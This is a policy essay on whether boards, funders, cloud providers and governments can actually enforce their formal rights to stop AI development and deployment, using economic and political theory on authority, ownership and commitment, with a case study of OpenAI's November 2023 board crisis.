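# Whether formal rights over AI development can be enforced: who controls the compute, the model weights and the deployment

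## What can be controlled in AI development, and who usually controls it

Boards of directors, foundations, customers and governments hold written powers to stop or restrict advanced AI systems. These powers are *formal rights*, which a law, charter, contract or policy grants to a *right holder*. *Actual control* is the ability to make something happen or to stop it, regardless of what is written in the documents. In AI development, one party often holds the formal right while another has actual control. The right holder gives an order, and the *operator*, the party whose staff and systems have to act, carries it out, delays it or refuses.

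Control of AI includes several powers that different parties can hold. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* distinguishes custody of a model, the authority to release it, control over who gets access, and the final say when these conflict. One company can have custody while another decides who gets access and a government claims the final say. To show how this happens, this section follows a model from the chips to its users.

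### From the chip factory to the stored model

Developers train and run AI models on *compute*, the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The chips depend on a handful of firms; Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* names Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Samsung. Sales are also concentrated among a few buyers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. A government can stop a shipment in a day by forbidding the sale, and a chipmaker can do the same by refusing to sell. The effect on AI development comes much later, because chips already installed keep running. Sales can resume, but the buyer cannot recover the lost months. Chips are also bulky, scarce and countable, which makes them easier to police than data or algorithms.

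Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta have their own AI laboratories. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit of compute) and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though both figures have wide margins of error. Developers sometimes rent from a competitor, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory.

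A cloud provider can quickly cut off a customer's access to compute. The June 2026 version of the standard customer agreement for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, allows AWS to suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose AWS to liability. AWS may also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". The clause does not require a court order. Suspension is easy to undo, but termination may not be, because AWS's promise to leave a customer's files in place for 30 days does not apply when it terminates for cause or at a government's request. Large AI developers usually negotiate their own terms, so the standard agreement is only a guide to what a cloud provider can do to them.

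The next step, training, occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The software periodically saves a copy of the partly trained model, so the developer's engineers can halt a run within minutes and resume it later from the last saved copy, though they have to repeat some work and the developer still pays rent on the idle chips. A director or an official who wants to halt the run can't do it directly and needs either the engineers or the company that rents out the chips to do it.

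Training produces a file of numbers called the *model weights*. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. This makes weights far easier to steal than a data centre. A thief or a departing employee can copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The holder of the weights can lock them away immediately and unlock them later. Deletion is final only if every copy is deleted, which an outsider can hardly verify.

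### Hosted access, and copies on other people's machines

Many of the strongest models reach the public through *hosted access*: the user sends a request over the network, and the provider's servers run the model and return only the answer. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model this way. Everything between the weights and the user, including accounts, servers, filters and the update process, makes up the *deployment pipeline*, and whoever runs the pipeline can close it. The provider can cut off one customer, a whole country or everybody by changing settings on its own machines. This takes hours at most, probably less time than deciding to do it. Customers who are cut off can no longer use the model at all, though no one can recall the work it has already done for them. The provider can restore service just as quickly. It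 can also repair a model without withdrawing it, since, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, the host of a closed model can push a fix to all its users.

A developer gives up direct control over a copy of its model when it hands that copy to a cloud partner. Amazon, for example, sells other companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's technical documentation page *Data protection* says that after the developer delivers a model, Amazon makes a full copy of the software that runs it and places the copy in special accounts that Amazon's own team owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, the logs or what customers type. A developer that wants its model off Bedrock therefore has to ask Amazon to remove it, while Amazon could take the model down without any action by the developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer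 may also lack operational control over the partner's chips that run its models, and so cannot switch them to research. The contract between Amazon and the developer presumably settles who must remove what, and how soon, but Amazon's team still has to carry out the removal.

A developer has even less control over a copy on the customer's own premises. Google offers its closed Gemini models this way, including a version for "air-gapped" sites, which have no connection to the internet or to Google. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that this version was authorised for US government work at the Secret and Top Secret levels. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists several Singaporean government agencies among the early users. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that the customer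 hosts, controls and manages the system, and that the software arrives on a portable drive. The installation is designed so that it can stay disconnected "in perpetuity", according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*. Google can refuse to send the next drive or go to court, but it cannot turn the model off remotely. Although the model is closed, in that the public cannot download it, the customer operates it and is the one able to shut it down.

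### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of a model, making it an *open-weight model* that anyone may download, run, alter or pass on. In November 2026, for instance, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the French company Mistral released those of Large 4, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported. The developer alone decides whether to release the weights, and it cannot reverse that decision. It can take down its own download page, but by then others have stored the file or put it up elsewhere, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the existing copies cannot be rolled back wholesale. Users can also ignore any fixes the developer issues. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that after the download there is no central point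 for monitoring how people use, adapt or redistribute the model. Developers can embed a watermark or fingerprint to help trace models derived from the original, but these signals are harder to sustain in open weights, and tracing a copy does not stop people from using it.

A government or a landlord can still restrict use of the largest open-weight models by closing down the companies that host them. These models need far more computing power than a household has, so many people use them through hosting companies. Closures would hinder casual users much more than a state or a well-funded criminal group.

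How much anyone gains by withdrawing a hosted model therefore depends on what people can download instead. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the number of days between a proprietary model setting a score and an open-weight model reaching it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

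Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones seems longer in hacking and cyber defence, the source of many arguments for withholding a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and placed it four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

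The general figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from May 2026, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private testers often run open models through outside hosts, and a poor host may lower the score and exaggerate the gap. The gap may also grow soon. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate of up to nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and find it harder to train on the outputs of American models. Raschka's later count shows no widening so far, but it might not show up yet if the newest models were already well advanced when these difficulties began. Even with a nine-month gap, an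 order to withdraw a hosted model would keep its abilities out of general reach for less than a year, unless the makers of open-weight models stop publishing.

### The kinds of formal right

The rights that people have tried to use over AI systems differ in whom they bind and in how directly they touch the model.

| Formal right | Usual holder | What the holder can order | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
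| Power to dismiss | Board of directors | Removal of the chief executive | Managers and staff, who must accept a successor |
| Charter veto | Foundation, trust or special class of shareholder | No release, or no change to the company's purpose | The developer's management and release team |
| Contract term | Customer, supplier or cloud company | A limit on use, or an end to service | Whichever party runs the system |
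| Licence requirement | Government agency | No export or sale without permission | The seller |
| Statutory power to withdraw a product | Market regulator | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The provider and its distributors |

A board that dismisses an executive changes who instructs the engineers, not the model itself, and it relies on the engineers to follow the new person's instructions. A charter veto applies directly to the model, but its holder has to learn of a planned release in time to forbid it. A licence requirement puts the burden on the seller, who may not lawfully proceed until the agency agrees, so an agency that does nothing has in effect refused. The power to withdraw a product applies after release. It can work well against a hosted model. If the weights have been published, the regulator can forbid further distribution by companies within its reach, but this doesn't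 remove the copies already made.

Many provisions that appear to give control over AI give no power to stop anything. A right to be informed requires the developer to report, and a right to be consulted requires it to listen before it decides, but it may then go ahead regardless. Only a *veto right* allows its holder to stop the developer. Two American state laws place enforceable duties on the developers of the most advanced models: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. According to Just Security, both require disclosure but don't empower regulators to halt a deployment. Disclosure is still useful because people can't use a veto if they don't know there is anything to block, and they are least likely to know about what happens inside the developer.

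### Use inside the company

A developer can use a model internally long before any customer sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects the most advanced systems to be used this way first, and found that governance of internal use was apparently absent. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how the internal version can differ from the one on sale. Companies often use models internally without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. They may also let a model read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Outside users get neither the less restricted model nor this access, so outsiders cannot see the riskier configuration.

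Rights that apply only when a model is released don't cover models that stay inside the company. The clearest example in Kwon and Casper's survey is a federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and prohibit them from deploying a model if they did not comply. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company that kept its model in-house could ignore the request without breaching the prohibition. Officials would also have to know which developers to ask, and they would have little reason to ask about a model that was never released.

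SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but they also require large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. This gives regulators a rather weak right to be informed, since they don't receive the underlying test data and cannot check the summaries independently. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term neither statute defines. The European Union's AI Act may reach further because it covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", though no one has yet tested how far that extends.

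Wider definitions would not settle the matter. Kwon and Casper concede that a strict line could burden ordinary research, because the same model may be tested and used for real work on the same day. Unlike a release, internal use tends to grow gradually out of experiments, without anyone deciding at a particular moment to deploy the model. Vetoes in charters and contracts have the same weakness if they cover only release, because the holder cannot block anything until the company proposes to release the model. By then, the model may have spent months helping to build its successor.

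## Why written rights hold or fail

Formal rights often go unused in ordinary firms too. Shareholders can replace directors and directors can overrule managers, but most weeks neither happens and the managers' plans go through. The reason is sometimes sensible delegation and sometimes a loss of control that the shareholders or directors haven't noticed.

### Knowing enough to say no

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. These correspond to formal rights and actual control. In the model, a right holder (the "principal") and an operator (the "agent") must choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at first. Some are bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and the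 holder succeeds with probability *E*, the operator with probability *e*.

If the holder learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the operator recommends. If only the operator learns them, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is still better for her than nothing. So although she can always overrule him, the operator in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is her chance of learning the facts and *e* is his. If *E* is 20% and *e* is 90%, the operator decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time and the holder 20%. In the remaining 8%, neither learns the facts and no project goes ahead.

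The damage depends on how far the holder's interests differ from the operator's. Let *B* be the value to the holder of her own favourite project, and α the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the operator's favourite. Before subtracting the effort she puts in, she can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. If *B* is 100, that is about 85 when α is 0.9 and about 42 when α is 0.3. Knowing the facts for certain, instead of relying on the operator, is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her, which is 19 when α is 0.9 and 73 when α is 0.3. A holder who trusts her operator therefore has little reason to investigate. If his interests drift away from hers and she fails to notice, she will go on investigating too little.

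The holder's right to overrule the operator can also make him less forthcoming. Aghion and Tirole show that, if he has information that would make her own inquiry easier, he gains by sharing it only if her preferred project would give him, on average, more than a fraction *e* of what he would get from his own. If *e* is 0.9, her project must give him over 90% of what his own would. A well-informed operator whose aims differ from the holder's does better by withholding the information.

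This gets worse when a rights holder supervises many operators, because she learns less about each. It also gets worse when a project will soon lose its value, because she spends less time checking it before she approves. Directors who wait for the papers before they get involved usually have little choice but to approve the annual report. When several owners share the benefit of checking, each may leave the work to the others.

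In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer supervision leads an operator to put less effort into finding good projects, because he expects the holder to override him. They contrast this with the policing of known wrongs such as embezzlement, where more checking simply improves behaviour. Rights over AI involve both kinds of supervision. The holder can police whether a company has skipped a required test, but needs the operator's knowledge to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

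An uninformed rights holder can still sometimes protect herself. The result that she approves whatever the operator proposes holds only if she prefers any project he might plausibly propose to no project at all. If one of those projects would seriously harm her, and the operator can prove which one it is, she can withhold approval until he shows that he isn't proposing it. A licence requirement works this way if the applicant must produce evidence that the agency can check.

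### Owning what the order depends on

In that model, the holder's order takes effect once she knows what she wants, because nobody disobeys. Real operators do not always obey, and they may be within their rights to refuse, because no contract covers every circumstance.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual control rights, which cover everything else. They assume that the residual rights belong to whoever owns the asset. Their simplest example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book turns out to be worth another print run, which the contract does not mention. The printer decides whether to print more copies because he owns the press.

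The printer will probably agree, since both sides can profit from the extra copies, but he can hold out for a larger share than he could if the publisher owned the press. How much larger depends on the publisher's *exit option*, meaning what it can get by leaving the arrangement. If another printer can do the job next week, the first one can't ask for much. Similarly, a developer that can move its training run to another cloud company has more bargaining power than one whose software works on only one company's chips.

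Grossman and Hart assume that the parties to a contract can renegotiate without cost and that both know the same facts. Under those assumptions, a printer and a publisher always reach the arrangement that is best for the two of them jointly, whoever owns the press. Ownership affects how they split the gains, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand. This result is less reassuring when a third party bears the risk, since a developer and its cloud provider can settle a dispute to their mutual profit and leave the public worse off.

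*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset, and shows how this gives the owner power over people. In one example, a yacht has a chef, a skipper and one rich customer, a tycoon. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that the tycoon values at 240. The skill is useless anywhere else, and the three cannot sign a long-term contract. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would give him 80, which is less than the training costs, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon. His half is 120, so he learns the cuisine. The tycoon has given no order and has no right to the chef's time, but the chef serves his interests because the tycoon can keep him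 off the yacht.

By the same logic, assets that are useless apart should have the same owner. If the chef owned the yacht's galley and the skipper owned its hull, each could hold up the other, and the tycoon would have to satisfy both. Model weights and compute are also useless apart, and several leading developers own their weights but rent their compute. Hart and Moore would count the extra hold-up as a waste, but it helps someone who wants a way to stop a model, because either owner can do it.

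Ownership also allows more precise control than a contract. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while a customer unhappy with one worker at another firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A government or customer that owns no assets inside an AI developer has the same limitation, and cutting off the whole developer may do far more damage than the problem warrants.

These theories need some care when the asset is a file. Grossman and Hart "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control", which works for a press in a locked shop. But a developer may legally own its weights while a copy runs in a data centre that its staff can't enter. If a thief takes another copy, the developer can still use its own but can't stop the thief from using the stolen one. For AI, the useful part of the theory is the power to exclude, and one has to find out in each case who actually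 has it.

### Power that the documents do not assign

Even when the holder's right is clear and leaves the operator no loophole, the operator can still build up power in other ways. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) distinguishes *de jure* power, which political institutions allocate, from *de facto* power, which groups get from wealth, weapons or organisation.

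In their model, a small elite competes for power with a large body of citizens. In each period the stronger side chooses the economic rules, such as whether landowners may hold wages down, and the next period's political system. The elite's strength is its total spending on influence multiplied by φ, which measures how well such spending works. The citizens' strength depends partly on luck, since nobody can predict how well a large group will organise, but democracy adds a fixed bonus, η. Citizens could also spend on influence, but in the model they don't because each has too little to gain.

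Each member of the elite keeps spending until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of extra influence over the outcome. If spending works equally well under both systems, the elite has the same odds of winning in both, because each of its *M* members spends η/(φ*M*) more under democracy. With ten members, a bonus η of 20 and φ equal to 1, each member spends 2 more, which cancels the bonus. The citizens have their new right, but its only lasting effect is that the elite spends more to win as often as before.

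The elite can fully offset its loss only under convenient assumptions. If influence gets more expensive the more one buys, or if money buys less influence in a democracy, the elite recovers only part of what it lost. Acemoglu and Robinson's main illustration is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept a low-wage plantation economy by taking the vote away again, obstructing workers who tried to leave, and using intimidation and lynching. This history fits the model but doesn't test it, because other forces also kept the South poor.

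A stronger right can even backfire. In the version of the model with a full offset, a larger η makes democracy worse for the elite, so its members spend more to escape it and become more likely to gain control. They can stop fighting and let democracy last only when η is very large. Reform has a better chance if it also makes influence less effective or reduces what the elite gains by winning. Adding a veto to a company's charter is therefore a weaker reform if the managers keep the same means and reasons to get round it.

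Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, list the means AI companies have for this purpose. They can refuse to comply, move or threaten to move to a laxer jurisdiction, lobby for favourable international rules, and keep their models closed so that officials can't see inside. The list doesn't show that companies have used these means to offset a formal right. Singh and Reuel also admit that it is hard to tell whether companies undermine states deliberately, whereas the mechanism in the 2008 model is deliberate. Better evidence would be a company that spent more on lobbying or on alternative suppliers after someone acquired a right over it.

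### Promises made before power shifts

Power also shifts for reasons unrelated to the right. A young company that needs money may sincerely grant its funders a veto, then a few years later earn enough revenue that it no longer needs them. If the funders expect this, they will give the promise less weight from the start. This is a *commitment problem*, in which others don't believe a promise because the person making it will later have both the reason and the power to break it.

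Political scientists worked out this logic for war. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when they could settle on the same terms and avoid the losses. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot commit to not using its future strength, so a declining state may attack while it still can. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced several apparently different kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts in power. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the losses the two sides would avoid by keeping the peace.

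For example, suppose two states divide 100 a year for three years. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 a year to the war. The declining state would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but from next year with probability only 0.2. Attacking now is worth 60 a year to it, or 180 in total. If it waits, the rising state can hand over the whole 100 this year. But from next year the rising state could get 70 a year by fighting, so it will concede no more than 30. The declining state can therefore get at most 160 by staying at peace, which is less than 180, so it attacks. Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 65 every year, but the rising state would have no reason to keep to it after the first year. If the declining state's probability of winning fell only to 0.5, it could count on up to 60 in each later year, and peace would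 be possible.

Right holders are usually in the position of a declining state, losing power over time. If their veto weakens each year, they may be tempted to use it early, perhaps on a model that doesn't deserve to be blocked. They may instead wait for a clearer case and find that the veto has little force by the time one arrives.

Reputation gives the powerful some reason to keep their promises, but only up to a point. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that a king who could simply keep the money he has borrowed has a good reason to repay it if he expects to borrow again. That reason weakens in a major war, when he may not survive long enough to need the next loan, or when he finds another lender. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were doing business there on a larger scale. Similarly, an AI company that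 keeps its promises to an investor or supplier because it needs that investor or supplier may stop when it finds another.

### How limits on a ruler become self-enforcing

North and Weingast study how England solved this problem. The early Stuart kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal and forced the lenders to renew the loan. They then received no interest for several years and were not repaid the principal until 1628. By the 1630s the Crown could not borrow from London or abroad.

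After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William and Mary, the monarch needed Parliament's consent to raise new taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit royal spending, and the king could no longer make law alone or dismiss judges who displeased him. Earlier kings had ignored formal rights like these, but North and Weingast argue that this time the rights were *self-enforcing*, meaning that the main parties had reason to keep the bargain after making it. The king knew that his opponents had already removed two kings and could remove a third. In return, Parliament voted him enough tax revenue to govern and to fight France, which removed most of his motive to seize other people's money.

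On this account, several checks kept Parliament from abusing its new position as the kings had. The Crown had to propose any expenditure and both houses had to approve it, while independent courts protected private contracts. The central apparatus that earlier kings had used to enforce their demands was also gone, and many interests would have opposed a new one. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, added a further check. It handled the government's loans and would have had to stop payment if the government had stopped paying its interest, so a king who defaulted on an old loan would have found it hard to spend a new one.

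Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) explains when the threat of removal restrains a ruler. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. If both resist him together, he falls. If only one resists, he stays in power and that group is worse off for trying. He can therefore exploit one group as long as the other stands aside, and each hesitates to resist because it doubts the other will join. A constitution helps by setting limits that both groups recognise, so that each expects the other to resist when the ruler breaks them. The text restrains the ruler only through this shared expectation. James II lost his throne after he shut his Whig opponents out of power and then turned on his own supporters, which gave the two groups a common cause.

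A chief executive also depends on others, including engineers, investors, cloud providers and large customers. A foundation's veto over a release is much stronger if they have agreed beforehand what would count as a breach, and if enough of them would stop cooperating after one. If each expects the others to keep cooperating, the foundation has to enforce the veto alone.

England's government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The long-term interest rate fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast reason that when a government borrows far more at lower interest rates, lenders must think it safer, but the evidence is open to other readings.

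Historians have disputed this account on several grounds. Gregory Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), examined returns on land and other private assets, found no break in 1688, and concluded that private property had been secure long before. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), pointed out that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the reforms, and that wars strongly affected them. David Stasavage, in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), argued that a parliament doesn't by itself make a government creditworthy. In Britain, lenders' confidence depended a good deal on whether the Whigs, the party closest to them, were in power.

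Gary Cox replied to the sceptics in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012). He accepted that North and Weingast had not picked out the right reforms, proposed a different set, and argued that the evidence does show a sharp change after the Revolution. His argument supports their date for the change better than their explanation of it. Clark's finding is also less damaging than it looks, since a king may leave private land alone and still cheat his creditors. Stasavage's objection is more serious for anyone who hopes to copy the English settlement, because the protection that the same written rules gave lenders varied with the majority in Parliament. This fits the idea of self-enforcement reasonably well, since rights held when the people who gained from them were strong enough to defend them.

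### Will the operator comply?

In a simple model, an operator complies with an order if the probability of detection times the penalty is at least as large as its gain from refusing. The numbers that follow are invented.

If an operator would gain 100 by running a model that the right holder has forbidden, and has a 50% chance of being caught and fined 150, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 150 = 75. This is less than the gain, so the operator runs the model anyway. To deter it, the holder would have to raise the chance of detection above two-thirds or the fine above 200. A public release with the same gain would almost certainly be detected, so a fine of 150 would be enough to deter it. A fine that deters forbidden releases may therefore fail to deter forbidden use inside the company.

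Now suppose the holder can cut off the operator's compute, reducing the gain from refusing to 20. The operator complies because the expected penalty of 75 is higher. It complies even if the holder has to catch it first, with an even chance of doing so. The operator would then keep the full 100 half the time and get only 20 the other half, for an average of 60, which is still below 75. Singh and Reuel suggest that a state could use this kind of power by restricting a company's access to chips, state-backed cloud services or the electricity grid, or just by threatening to.

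A threat works only if the operator believes it, and cutting off compute also hurts the holder. A cloud company loses the rent, a government loses a service that its own offices may use, and either may end up in court. Suppose the forbidden model does the holder 60 units of harm, and a cut-off would prevent all of it. If the holder would lose 40 by cutting off compute, it will go ahead. If it would lose 80, it is better off putting up with the harm, and an operator that knows this still expects to gain the full 100, so it refuses. The threat stops being credible once the holder's loss from acting passes 60, even though its right hasn't changed.

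Operators seldom know the holder's costs exactly. In this example, the operator complies if it thinks the holder is at least 62.5% likely to cut it off after catching it, because its expected gain is then 75 or less. A threat that the holder might not carry out can therefore still be of some use, unless everybody knows it is a bluff.

Small breaches are harder to deter than large ones. Aghion and Tirole describe a rights holder who can reverse a decision only at a large loss to itself, and so does it only when even more is at stake. If each breach harms the holder by 30 and cutting off the operator would harm it by 40, the holder lets each breach pass, and after three it has lost 90. A patient holder that deals with many operators may accept a loss on the first breach to show the others that it will enforce its rights. A government can do that with an industry, but a customer with one supplier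 has less to gain from such a reputation.

Cutting off the operator's compute also harms the holder more as the holder comes to rely on the operator's model, so a threat that was credible when the parties signed may no longer be credible a few years later. One remedy is to supply compute under a licence that lapses unless the holder renews it, so that no one has to order the cut-off. But the lapse would still harm the holder, and an operator that expects the holder to give in and renew has little reason to fear it.

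## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Much of the evidence about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders and Microsoft of betraying its charitable purpose. The jury rejected his claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case had already made private messages and sworn testimony public.

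### What the board could order, and what it needed from others

OpenAI was a charity that controlled a for-profit company. Fried and Reiter explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that investors bought equity in the company, but the charity's directors controlled it and could override them. When the board announced Altman's departure, it described the charity as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" (OpenAI, 2023). Its independent directors held no equity. The directors plainly had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and the law firm that later reviewed the events agreed that they had acted within their discretion.

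The board had six members, according to Musk's complaint, reproduced by HackerNoon. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said he had thought it impossible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman.

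After dismissing him, the directors needed other people's cooperation to run OpenAI. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. Its first investment, in 2019, gave it exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but its contract gave it a say over some major decisions. The staff could resign. A sale of employee shares was pending, so many employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed.

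The directors also lacked information. Toner and McCauley testified that nobody had told them in advance about ChatGPT's November 2022 release, and that they learned of it from screenshots on social media. Altman replied that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but accepted that he had probably not emailed them about the release. By the autumn of 2023 the independent directors were relying heavily on Sutskever. He gave them a 52-page document which, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* reports, accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted under oath that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved.

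### From Friday to Wednesday

The board told Murati on Thursday evening that she would be interim chief executive. She warned Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Kevin Scott, its technology chief, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. At noon on Friday, Pacific time, the directors told Altman he was dismissed and published their announcement. The only reason they gave was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had hindered their work, and they offered no example. They also removed Brockman from the board and said he would stay on as an executive, but he resigned within hours. So did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

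Microsoft did not publicly oppose the board. In a statement that day, Nadella said he remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team", and that a long-term agreement gave Microsoft full access to everything it needed (Microsoft, 2023).

In private, Nadella was looking for alternatives. On Saturday evening he forwarded Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary and could file them on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff and match their pay and unvested equity.

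That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. The Marketing AI Institute quotes Toner publicly denying that she brought about the call with Anthropic and that the other directors supported a merger.

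On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to lead a new research team. In the same statement he said he looked forward to getting to know Shear.

By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft. Shear, the board's second interim chief executive, threatened to resign unless the directors gave evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Fortune (2023) reported that Nadella had told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and had signalled that Microsoft would want a larger part in OpenAI's governance.

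On Tuesday the dispute was over who would sit on the next board, and Altman texted Microsoft's executives to test possible names. An unredacted version of the thread, described in a later GeekWire report, shows that Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to a former Amazon director because of their ties to competitors. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, too risky, but Altman asked whether Microsoft could accept him, and it did. Nadella said in court that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. OpenAI announced the agreement that night, and on Wednesday 22 November Meyer (2023) called the outcome "pretty ideal for Microsoft".

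### What each side could get by walking away

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much stronger. Without it, 700 people would have had to find jobs separately or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company, and they could have lost the value of their shares. Microsoft could hire them as a group, and it had the chips and a licence to the technology they had been working on. If they had left, the directors would have kept legal control of OpenAI but had almost no staff to run it.

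Microsoft had a good alternative to keeping OpenAI intact, but an expensive one. Its licence protected its existing products. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports Nadella's testimony that the technology would not have simply disappeared if OpenAI had imploded: "We have agency." But future models depended on OpenAI's researchers, and hiring them would have cost about $25 billion. Nadella called this "definitely not my preferred thing", though better than watching them go to a competitor. Microsoft therefore had good reason to accept a settlement that kept OpenAI intact, even if that meant conceding something to the directors.

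Microsoft does not seem to have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing. It publicly promised to continue the partnership, and the messages that GeekWire published are about hiring and board seats. Microsoft's compute mattered mainly because it gave the departing staff somewhere to work.

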